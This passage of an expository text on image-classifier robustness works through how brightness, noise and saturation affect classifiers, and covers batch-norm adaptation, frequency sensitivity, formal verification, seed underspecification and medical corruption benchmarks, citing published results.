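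Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes each pixel independently, so the variances add and the score changes by a random amount with variance $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2$. The standard deviation of this change is $\sigma\|w\|$, where $\|w\| = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$ is the length of the weight vector. Positive and negative weights don't cancel, because each weight is squared.

Suppose a diseased patient's scan has a score of 2, the weights add up to 10, and their length is 15. Brightening by 0.1, or about 26 on the 255 scale, raises the score to 3. Darkening by 0.1 lowers it to 1, so neither change can flip the prediction. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.5. The prediction flips if the score drops by more than 2, which is 1.33 standard deviations, and this happens about 9% of the time. (Both calculations ignore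 clipping.)

A brightness change can do as much damage as noise, or more. If the weights added up to 100 and still had a length of 15, darkening by 0.1 would lower the score by 10 and flip the prediction, while the effect of noise would stay the same. If the signs of the weights were random, their sum would typically be about as large as their length, so a brightness change and noise of equal strength would do about equal damage.

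A saturation factor of $s$ changes the picture by $(s-1)(x-g)$, where $g$ holds each pixel's grey value, and changes the score by

$$(s-1)\,K, \quad \text{where } K = w\cdot(x-g)$$

$K$ is the part of the score that comes from colour. If $K$ is 3 in our example, a saturation factor of 0.6 lowers the score by 1.2, from 2 to 0.8, and the prediction does not change. Removing all colour lowers the score to −1, which changes the prediction. The change happens once the factor falls below one third. $K$ depends on the picture as well as the weights. It is zero for a grey X-ray, but it may be large for a slide of stained tissue.

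### Where deep networks depart from the linear picture

A deep network alternates weighted sums with nonlinear steps. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. As long as a change to the picture does not push any of the network's internal numbers across zero, the network behaves exactly like a linear classifier, and the formulas above apply. A larger change pushes some of them across zero, which changes the effective weights.

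*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm for finding all these switching points along a straight line between two pictures. Uniform brightening without clipping moves a picture along such a line, so a plot of the score against brightness consists of straight pieces joined end to end. The score can fall and then rise again, so a network may misclassify a picture at a brightness of +0.1 and classify it correctly at +0.2. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that several networks violate the core assumption of a well-known explanation of adversarial examples, which attributes them to networks behaving almost linearly.

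The linear picture still makes a useful prediction about how far away the nearest error is. In a linear classifier, the smallest change that flips the prediction has a length equal to the margin divided by $\|w\|$, or 2/15 = 0.13 in our example. The error rate in noise, $\mu$, depends on the same ratio, so the distance $d$ to the nearest error follows from it:

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point with a share $\mu$ of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. For an error rate of 9%, it is −1.33, which gives 0.13 again.

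*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies this formula to CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 values each. If a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at a noise level of 0.1, the formula implies that there is a misclassified picture at a distance of 0.23 from the original. The noisy copies lie about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ = 5.5 away, more than 20 times as far. An adversarial change can be this much smaller because it lies entirely in the direction that affects the score most, while random noise is spread over thousands of directions, most of which barely affect the score.

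To test the formula on neural networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network got 1% of the noisy copies of a picture wrong. They then searched for the nearest error around the clean picture. For most pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to the formula's linear prediction. The exceptions included a photograph of a panda. The formula predicted that the network would mistake it for a miniature poodle at a distance of 0.25, and the search found such an error at 0.19, but a search for any wrong label found one at 0.02.

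For any classifier, linear or not, a theorem shows that if it gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies wrong, and $\mu$ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A developer therefore cannot remove the adversarial errors around noisy pictures without making errors on noisy copies extremely rare. The theorem does not cover fog or contrast, and networks trained to resist adversarial changes did worse on both.

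### Stored averages that no longer fit

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal numbers in a steady range. Each of these numbers measures a feature, such as the strength of an edge. The layer subtracts the feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

$$\hat z = \frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the layer computes the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ from each batch of pictures. After training, it normally uses fixed values estimated from the training pictures.

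Suppose a feature had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in training. Normalization then turns a value of 7 into +1. If a new scanner produces paler pictures, the feature's mean might fall to 3 and its standard deviation to 1, and the value that used to be 7 would be 4. Normalizing with the stored statistics turns 4 into −0.5, which a ReLU would set to zero. Normalizing with statistics from the new pictures turns 4 into +1, the same result as in training.

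In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) tested this remedy on ImageNet-C by recomputing the means and variances on corrupted pictures, without using labels or changing the network's weights. ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.7 to 62.2, and its average accuracy on corrupted pictures rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. All 25 standard networks they tried improved, often by about 10 points of mCE. The mCE of the network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix fell from 53.6 to 45.4.

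Small batches give unreliable statistics, so Schneider and colleagues also blended the new values with the stored ones. For a batch of $n$ pictures, the blended mean is

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{stored}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{new}}$$

and the variance follows the same rule. The stored statistics count as much as $N$ pictures would. The table shows ResNet-50's mCE, which is 76.7 without any adjustment.

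| New pictures in the batch | $N$ = 1 | $N$ = 16 | $N$ = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.2 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 62.1 |

The network does worse than AlexNet (100) when it has only one picture and gives little weight to the stored statistics. A sensible blend of the stored statistics and those computed from the new pictures helps even with one picture, and 32 pictures are enough for most of the benefit.

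Two other groups found similar gains in 2020. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, by Nado, Padhy and colleagues, reported an mCE of 60.3 and showed that corrupted images push a network's internal values outside their training range. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* also reported a significant improvement.

Outdated statistics explain only part of the loss. ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of clean pictures correctly, and corruption lowers that by 37 points on average. The new statistics recover 11.5 of those points, just under a third. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which stores no training statistics, still had an mCE of 72.4.

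The method also needs a batch in which all the pictures have changed in the same way. When Schneider and colleagues mixed all the corruptions and severity levels, the error rate fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The benefit also disappeared for networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, and the largest of these got slightly worse. Nado and colleagues also had mixed results with networks first trained on other data, and weaker results on more natural kinds of shift.

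The method seems well suited to a hospital, where thousands of scans come from the same machine, but the statistics of a batch depend on the patients as well as the scanner. Schneider and colleagues advise shuffling the images so that each batch contains a fair mix of classes. If a batch came from a ward where nearly everyone was ill, the layer could subtract part of the disease's signal. The result for one patient would also depend on which other patients were in the batch.

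### Fine detail and slow variation

The linear example showed that the damage from a corruption depends on how it lines up with the weights. Spatial frequency can describe this for whole families of corruptions. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that vary slowly across the frame (low frequencies) to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel (high frequencies). In ordinary photographs, the broad patterns are much stronger than the fine ones. Gaussian noise has equal strength at all frequencies, so it stands out most among the fine patterns. Fog and reduced contrast mainly affect the broad ones.

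In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) first showed that networks can use both ends of this range. They trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet pictures. With only low frequencies, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy was still above 30%. With only high frequencies, they looked almost blank to people, but a network could still classify more than 50% correctly.

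Adding one wave pattern at a time to ordinary pictures showed that a normally trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. This is probably because noise makes fine detail unreliable during training, so the network learns to depend on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast damage.

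The table shows the accuracy of five versions of ResNet-50. Two of them filter the image before it reaches the network, one removing high frequencies and the other removing only the lowest. AutoAugment trains on a varied mixture of image edits, but Yin and colleagues removed brightness and contrast changes from that mixture.

| Pictures | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise training | High frequencies removed | Lowest frequencies removed | AutoAugment |
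|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76% | 74% | 71% | 75% | 77% |
| Brightness | 70% | 67% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| Fog | 57% | 47% | 40% | 65% | 65% |
| Contrast | 44% | 36% | 35% | 49% | 57% |
| Gaussian noise | 45% | 70% | 49% | 40% | 58% |

Noise training raises accuracy by 25 points on noisy pictures but lowers it by 10 points in fog and 9 at low contrast. The filters produce the same trade-off without any noise in training, which is good evidence that frequency is part of the cause. Noise training lowers accuracy on brightened pictures only slightly, and may not do so in every network. When Ford and colleagues trained a different network, Inception v3, with noise, its accuracy on brightened pictures hardly changed (68.6% before and 68.8% after), though it lost 6 points on both fog and contrast.

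The ordinary ResNet-50 scores 45% on noisy images here, compared with 29% in Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, largely because Yin and colleagues corrupted the images in memory instead of saving them as JPEG files. Compression changes the grain of the noise, which greatly affects networks trained on noise. Ford and colleagues found that noise training raised Inception v3's accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27 points without compression but by only 4 with it. At the strongest noise level, the noise-trained network classified 57% of images correctly without compression and 10% with it, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

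One experiment by Yin and colleagues contradicts the simple version of the frequency account. They trained a network on "fog noise", which they created to have the same strength as fog at every frequency. If frequency were all that mattered, this should have protected the network against fog, but accuracy fell from 96% to 91% in the mildest fog and from 74% to 46% in the thickest. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies because photographs contain little there, but cannot do without low ones. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, also found that a network's sensitivity to different frequencies depends on the dataset, the training method and the network's design. The account therefore works best for noise and other high-frequency corruptions, and is not a reliable way to predict how an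 untested network will handle a low-frequency one.

### Why noise can hide a lesion but not a dog

Noise in a photograph often causes the network to misclassify an object that people can still recognise. With a faint lesion, noise may destroy the information needed to detect it, and we can calculate when this happens.

Suppose a lesion changes the picture by a pattern $s$, and a classifier knows the lesion's exact shape and position. The best weights are then the pattern itself. A picture with the lesion scores $\|s\|^2$ higher than the same picture without it, while noise moves the score with a standard deviation of $\sigma\|s\|$. The two cases are therefore $\|s\|/\sigma$ standard deviations apart. If they are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

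$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\|s\|}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of a given point.

A lesion of 10 by 10 pixels that is 0.02 brighter than its surroundings has a pattern of length $0.02\times\sqrt{100}$ = 0.2. At a noise level of 0.1, images with and without the lesion are 2 standard deviations apart, and even the best possible classifier is wrong 16% of the time. At a noise level of 0.2, it is wrong 31% of the time. No training method or filter can reduce these error rates, and a real classifier has a harder task because it must also find the lesion. A dog that covers 100 by 100 pixels and differs from the background by 0.2 has a pattern of length 20. At a noise level of 0.2, images with and without the dog are 100 standard deviations apart, so noise will almost never hide it. Uniform brightening leaves the pattern $s$ unchanged unless clipping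 removes it.

The size of the distinguishing detail matters, not the size of the animal, because telling two similar breeds apart may depend on a patch as small as a lesion.

The photograph experiments support the argument about dogs. Noise training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on noisy pictures from 45% to 70%, close to its 74% on clean ones, so the noisy pictures still contained most of the information needed to classify them. Results on CIFAR-10, where an object covers far fewer pixels, are less clear. Ford and colleagues trained a network at noise levels up to 0.15, and it reached 77.5% on noisy test pictures, compared with 95% for an ordinary network on clean ones. Lost information could explain this gap, but so could memorisation, since the network got 99.9% of its noisy training pictures right and had probably memorised many of them.

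The claim about lesions is a calculation, and results from animal photographs cannot confirm it. To test it directly, researchers would add noise to scans with lesions of known size and contrast, train a classifier on the noisy scans, and compare its errors with those the formula predicts.

### What a proof about brightness covers

Testing a picture at ten brightness settings proves nothing about the settings in between. Formal verification uses a program called a verifier to check a whole range, such as all brightness changes between −0.1 and +0.1. Given a network, a picture and a range, the verifier proves that the label stays the same throughout, finds a setting that changes it, or runs out of time. In an aircraft collision-avoidance network, Sotoudeh and Thakur's exact method revealed a zone where the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong one, which testing at separate points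 had missed.

A brightness change adds the same number, $b$, to every pixel value, while independent changes can differ from one value to the next. In the linear classifier, a brightness change of up to $\varepsilon$ moves the score by at most $\varepsilon\,|\sum_i w_i|$. An adversary who can change each value separately by up to $\varepsilon$ can raise those with positive weights and lower the others, which moves the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. Suppose the classifier with a margin of 2 has 10,000 weights, each about 0.15 in size. Their length is 15, as before, but their absolute values add up to 1,500. Independent changes of about 0.0013, a third of one step on the 255 scale, can then flip the prediction, while a brightness change has to reach 0.2 to do so.

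A uniform brightness change is one of the changes allowed when each pixel can vary independently by up to the same amount. A proof that the prediction stays the same under all such independent changes therefore covers brightness too, but a proof for brightness alone does not cover the rest.

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, verified an Airbus prototype that sorts small grey pictures into aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. The network has about 8,000 ReLU units and an accuracy of 85.3%. To encode brightness, they added an input, $b$, which feeds into every pixel with a weight of 1, then fixed the picture and let only $b$ vary. Contrast also takes one number, which scales each pixel's distance from a fixed mean. A saturation change has the same form. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks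 Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019) extends verification to saturation and hue by inserting layers in front of the network.

If a setting within a narrow range changes the network's prediction, any wider range also includes that setting, so Elboher and colleagues could infer 59% of the results for brightness and pixel changes without running the verifier. They still had to allow up to 80 hours per picture, and the verifier did not finish on 48 of the 1,145 pictures. The network was much more vulnerable to "noise" than to brightness or contrast changes. But "noise" here means the worst possible combination of independent pixel changes, not random grain, so it is always at least as harmful as a brightness change of the same size.

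*Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations* (DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam) reports the opposite result for small networks that classify chest X-rays and skin lesions at 28 by 28 pixels. For one X-ray network, the verifiers found 23 failures under brightness changes and 1 under independent changes. However, the brightness changes were larger, up to 5 or 10 steps on the 255 scale, compared with up to 1 or 3 for the independent ones. The result therefore shows that these networks can fail after a modest change in exposure, but not that brightness changes are more dangerous than independent ones. Each setting also used only 20 correctly classified pictures, and the 23 failures include some duplicates because two verifiers checked each picture.

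A proof of this kind covers one picture, one network and one formula for brightness. It does not carry over to another patient's picture, to a scanner that brightens dark areas more than light ones, or to camera movements. For a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible, *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) could certify only 16% of test pictures against camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% against rotations of one degree. *CalCErt* (2026) reports that work on certified robustness in medicine has only recently begun.

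## Models that tie on the test set and differ under shift

Training the same network twice usually produces two different classifiers, because training starts from random parameter values and takes the pictures in a random order. A number called the seed determines both the starting values and the order. The two classifiers can have the same accuracy on the i.i.d. test set but lose different amounts of accuracy when the pictures change.

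D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on the i.i.d. test set, even with the same network design and training data. This is a problem when those classifiers behave differently on other data, because developers cannot use the test set to choose between them.

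Suppose two features of a scan indicate a disease. The first is a broad pattern that averages +2 in diseased patients and −2 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The second is a fine pattern that is always one tenth as strong as the first in the training data. A classifier that uses either feature alone, and predicts disease when it is above zero, is right for 97.7% of patients. If a new scanner adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features, accuracy falls to 96.3% for the broad pattern and 65% for the fine one. It is impossible to tell from the training data which feature is safer, so which one the network relies on may depend on the random seed.

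Underspecification makes identically trained copies of a network differ from one another. A spurious correlation, such as the one between cats and indoor backgrounds, causes a different kind of failure, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural. They expect identically trained copies to share this failure, because the correlation helps every copy classify the training images.

### Fifty copies of ResNet-50

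To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues train a network many times, changing only the random seed, and compare how much the scores vary on the i.i.d. test set and on stress tests. A stress test uses images altered or selected to differ from the i.i.d. test set. A drop in the average score is not enough to show underspecification, because every copy of the network could drop by the same amount.

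They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on 300 million other pictures. The BiT copies shared that first stage and differed only in their final training on ImageNet. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets, in percentage points. The four corruptions come from ImageNet-C at its strongest level. ObjectNet contains unaltered photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

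| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the spread in scores across seeds is more than 20 times as large on pixelated pictures as on clean ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 95% of copies score between 15% and 24% on pixelated pictures, although their scores on clean ones are almost identical. When brightness changes, all copies lose about 15 points, and their scores differ by only a few tenths of a point depending on the seed. The four corruptions do not include noise or saturation, and milder corruptions may produce smaller spreads.

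Training on 300 million extra pictures made BiT much more accurate on every test, but its copies still differed from one another. Their accuracy varied less than that of ResNet-50's copies under pixelation and more under contrast changes. The contrast comparison is somewhat skewed against BiT, because ResNet-50 got only 9% of those pictures right, which left its accuracy less room to vary.

D'Amour and colleagues also checked whether the copies that did best on one test did best on another. The correlations between clean accuracy and accuracy on each corruption were weak, as were those between different corruptions, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. A correlation has to exceed about 0.28 with 50 copies, or about 0.36 with 30, for its interval to exclude zero, so the study could have missed moderate correlations. Still, a developer who kept the copy that did best on pixelated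 pictures would have little reason to expect it to do best at low contrast.

The rank correlation between the copies' accuracy on clean pictures and on ObjectNet was 0.22 for ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.47) and 0.47 for BiT (0.13 to 0.71). D'Amour and colleagues then tested whether the scores varied more than they would if errors fell on the copies at random. The spread on clean pictures was consistent with chance (p = 0.20 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT), but the spread on ObjectNet was much larger than chance would typically produce (p = 0.002 and below 0.001). Some copies really are better than others on ObjectNet, but the small differences on clean pictures may be chance, in which case they could not predict which copies do better on ObjectNet.

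Models with similar average accuracy also disagree on many individual pictures. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 give different labels to 16% of clean ImageNet pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures. For BiT, the figures are 6% and 25%.

### An unseen camera and different skin types

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with two medical classifiers, training ten copies of each. The first detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. They pretrained it on ImageNet, then trained it on eye photographs from the United States and India. The ten copies differed only in the random start of this second stage.

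The stress test used 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from training. The copies' AUCs varied more on these than on the 3,712 photographs in the ordinary test set. A smaller test set produces more variation by chance, but the difference remained when D'Amour and colleagues used a statistical test that accounts for its size (p = 0.007). Their chart plots each copy's distance from the average in units of the spread on the ordinary test set, so it shows that the copies differ more on the new camera but not by how many AUC points.

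A classifier is well calibrated if its predicted risks match actual rates of disease, so that about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk have the disease. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that refers patients above a fixed risk level could therefore refer different patients depending on which copy it received.

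The second classifier identifies skin conditions in photographs. D'Amour and colleagues divided its test set by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Accuracy varied more between copies within some skin types than it did overall. To check whether the groups' small size explained this, they shuffled the skin-type labels and measured the variation in the resulting random groups. Only for type IV, with 798 photographs, did accuracy vary more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). The p-values for types II, III and V ranged from 0.29 to 0.54.

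The skin results are much weaker evidence than the ImageNet results. If the four tests were independent, at least one would give a p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time by chance, and D'Amour and colleagues describe the skin results as exploratory. The retinopathy result is stronger, but it concerns only one new camera type.

### What the seed does to claims of superiority

Many medical papers claim that a new method beats an older one after training each method once. Part of the lead could come from a lucky seed. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added this possibility to an existing formula for the probability that the apparent winner is really the worse method. The uncertainty in the lead becomes

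$$SE^2 = SE_{\text{images}}^2 + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2$$

where $SE_{\text{images}}$ is the uncertainty from having a limited number of test images, and $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations across seeds for the two methods. More test images shrink the first term but leave the other two unchanged.

Sanchez and colleagues set both seed terms to 1 percentage point. This gives a standard error of $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}$ = 1.41 points, even with unlimited test images. A lead of 1 point is 0.71 standard errors, so the apparent winner has a 24% chance of being the worse method. To bring this chance below 5%, the lead must exceed 1.645 × 1.41 = 2.3 points.

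The next table applies the formula to segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or tumour and is scored on how well its outline overlaps with an expert's. It uses Sanchez and colleagues' settings: a standard deviation of 19.7 points between images and a correlation of 0.67 between the two methods' scores.

| Test images | Lead needed, ignoring the seed | Lead needed, with seed variation |
|---|---|---|
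| 100 | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 2.3 points |

Sanchez and colleagues simulated the same effect for classification. They found that a 6-point lead still carries more than a 5% risk of a false claim when the test set has fewer than 300 images. They conclude that researchers generally need a lead of more than 3 points to be confident.

These thresholds depend a lot on the assumed seed variation. The 1-point value is typical of earlier studies, where variation ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points on test sets of 16 to 188 images. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger test sets, and the 50 copies of ResNet-50 varied by 0.1 points on clean ImageNet. With that much variation, the minimum lead would be about 0.2 points. But if each method's accuracy varied as much as ResNet-50's does on pixelated pictures, the minimum would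 be 5.6 points. Claims that a method is more robust may therefore need more evidence than claims that it is more accurate.

Researchers can reduce the problem by training several copies with each method and comparing averages. With ten copies per method, the 2.3-point minimum falls to 0.7 points. A hospital choosing between two existing classifiers does not need the correction, because their seeds are fixed and the hospital is comparing the classifiers themselves rather than the methods used to train them.

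### Accuracy that rises together

Other experiments seem to contradict these results. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple linear classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on the i.i.d. test set against its accuracy under a distribution shift, after transforming both with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The transformation stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 98% to 99% covers more distance on the plot than going from 50% to 51%.

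For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to newly collected photographs (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to newly collected photographs (ImageNetV2) | 0.996 |
| Fog added to CIFAR-10 | 0.990 |
| Satellite pictures from later years | 0.984 |
| Brightness added to CIFAR-10 | 0.940 |
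| Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 | 0.44 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.40 |

Changing a model's size, training time or number of training pictures mostly moved it along the line. The models still lost accuracy under shift, but the loss was predictable, and the most accurate model on the i.i.d. test set was usually among the best on the shifted one.

Miller and colleagues explain the straight lines with a simple model in which pictures of two classes form two round clouds of points. A linear classifier's accuracy is $\Phi(m)$, where $m$ is the distance from the centre of a cloud to the classifier's boundary, in standard deviations. Suppose a shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their width by $\gamma$. Every classifier's $m$ then changes by the same factor:

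$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy under shift}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{i.i.d. accuracy})$$

If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 88%, or from 80% to 72%. The shift may also push the clouds in a random direction, but when the images have many pixels, this direction almost never matches the one a given classifier uses.

The rule fails under Gaussian noise when features differ in strength. In the scan example, both classifiers start with $m = 2$, but noise lowers $m$ to 1.79 for the broad pattern and 0.39 for the fine one. If the noise were proportional to each feature's variation, both classifiers would lose the same amount. Miller and colleagues tested this with noise that had the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images, and $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

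The straight lines and the differences between seeds are compatible because the two groups compared very different ranges of models. Suppose accuracy on a stress test equals i.i.d. accuracy minus a constant, plus random scatter with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Across models whose i.i.d. accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, $R^2$ would be 0.975. Across copies whose i.i.d. accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, it would be 0.002. The scatter is the same in both cases, but among near-identical copies it accounts for almost all the variation in stress-test accuracy. I.i.d. accuracy is therefore useful for rejecting a much worse model but not for choosing among models that are nearly tied.

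The tissue slides are an exception, because the models disagreed on them across the whole range of accuracy. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging ten seeds for each model left $R^2$ at 0.39, so the seed alone does not explain the disagreement. Training with random colour changes that imitate differences between hospitals improved accuracy at the new hospital and raised $R^2$ to 0.77, or 0.95 after averaging over seeds. This suggests much of the disagreement came from how each model handled colour.

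The test set may also have contributed to the scatter. Its 85,054 image patches come from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide look alike. When Miller and colleagues built CIFAR-10 test sets from altered copies of very few photographs, the points also scattered much more widely around the line.

### Corruptions as a guide to natural shifts

A straight line also gives researchers a fairer way to measure robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define a model's effective robustness as

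$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{iid}}(f))$$

where $\beta$ is the accuracy under shift that the line for ordinary models predicts. If the line predicts 70% and a model scores 73%, its effective robustness is 3 points. A model that is simply more accurate everywhere scores zero.

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions to test whether models that resist synthetic corruptions also resist natural shifts, meaning changes in unaltered photographs. The table gives correlations between effective robustness to synthetic corruptions and to natural shifts, excluding the ordinary models that define the line. The video columns use single frames and the worst result among neighbouring frames.

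| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Video frames | Worst nearby frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Saturation | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Robustness to brightness and saturation changes predicts how a model handles newly collected photographs better than robustness to noise does, but robustness to noise is the better predictor of stability between video frames. The brightness and saturation rows use corrupted images saved to disk. When Taori and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory instead, the correlations with ObjectNet dropped to 0.11 for brightness and 0.08 for saturation, so even the better predictors are sensitive to how the corruptions are applied.

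The correlations also do not mean that training on brighter pictures protects a model against natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, ResNet-50 networks trained with brightness or saturation changes scored about 0.3 points below the line, much like an ordinary ResNet-50. Training on far more data helped most, but the benefits were small and inconsistent. At best, it cut the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

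The strongest counter-evidence comes from ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Taori and colleagues tested the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix and found effective robustness of 14.2 points on ImageNet-C, 10.2 on ImageNet-R and about zero on ImageNetV2. Training on altered pictures can therefore help with a large natural change in style without helping with the subtler differences between two collections of ordinary photographs.

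A follow-up, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others, and proposed three properties for choosing them. Likewise, in Taori and colleagues' table, brightness alone predicts performance on new photographs better than the average over all corruptions does. A developer who expects a new camera or a new hospital therefore has to choose corruptions that resemble that change, and check them against real pictures from the new source.

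## Controlled image changes on medical images

The faults in a medical image depend on the equipment that made it. An X-ray detector produces grainy pictures at a low dose, and a microscope slide can contain an air bubble. An ultrasound scan has no colour, so reducing its saturation has no effect. Researchers who test medical classifiers therefore have to choose corruptions that the equipment could cause, and their results depend heavily on that choice.

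### Corruptions matched to each imaging method

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) adapts the design of ImageNet-C to 12 medical image datasets from nine imaging methods. It applies JPEG compression and pixelation to every dataset and takes the other corruptions from earlier research on each imaging method. The table shows the corruptions chosen for five kinds of image.

| Pictures | Brightness, contrast and colour | Noise | Other |
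|---|---|---|---|
| Stained tissue, blood cells | Brighter, darker, more and less contrast, saturation | None | Blur, stain deposits, air bubbles |
| Chest X-rays, abdominal CT | Brighter, darker, more and less contrast, gamma | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Blur |
| Close-ups of skin | Brighter, darker, more and less contrast | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Blur, black corners, printed characters |
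| Photographs of the retina | Darker, less contrast | Gaussian, speckle | Blur |
| Breast ultrasound | Brighter, darker, less contrast | Speckle | Blur |

Speckle is grain that is stronger in brighter parts of the image. In ultrasound, scattered sound waves cause it. Gamma correction raises each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a fixed power. It leaves black and white unchanged and shifts the greys between them. For example, a power of 2 turns 0.5 into 0.25.

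These kinds of corruption are realistic for the equipment, but their strengths are harder to judge. Di Salvo and colleagues set five levels of strength for each collection after reviewing earlier work, so a level does not correspond to a measured difference between two scanners. In their brightening example, the factor rises from 1.1 at level 1 to 1.9 at level 5, where every pixel value above 134 becomes 255.

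They trained five networks on each collection, starting from ImageNet weights, and averaged the results over three seeds. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over the 12 collections. The values in the last two columns come from applying the corruption-error formula to balanced error, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. "Colour" covers brightness, contrast and saturation.

| Network | Unaltered | Corrupted | Loss | Noise error | Colour error |
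|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 points | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 points | 110 | 148 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 points | 124 | 124 |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 points | 87 | 84 |
| ViT-B | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 points | 50 | 80 |

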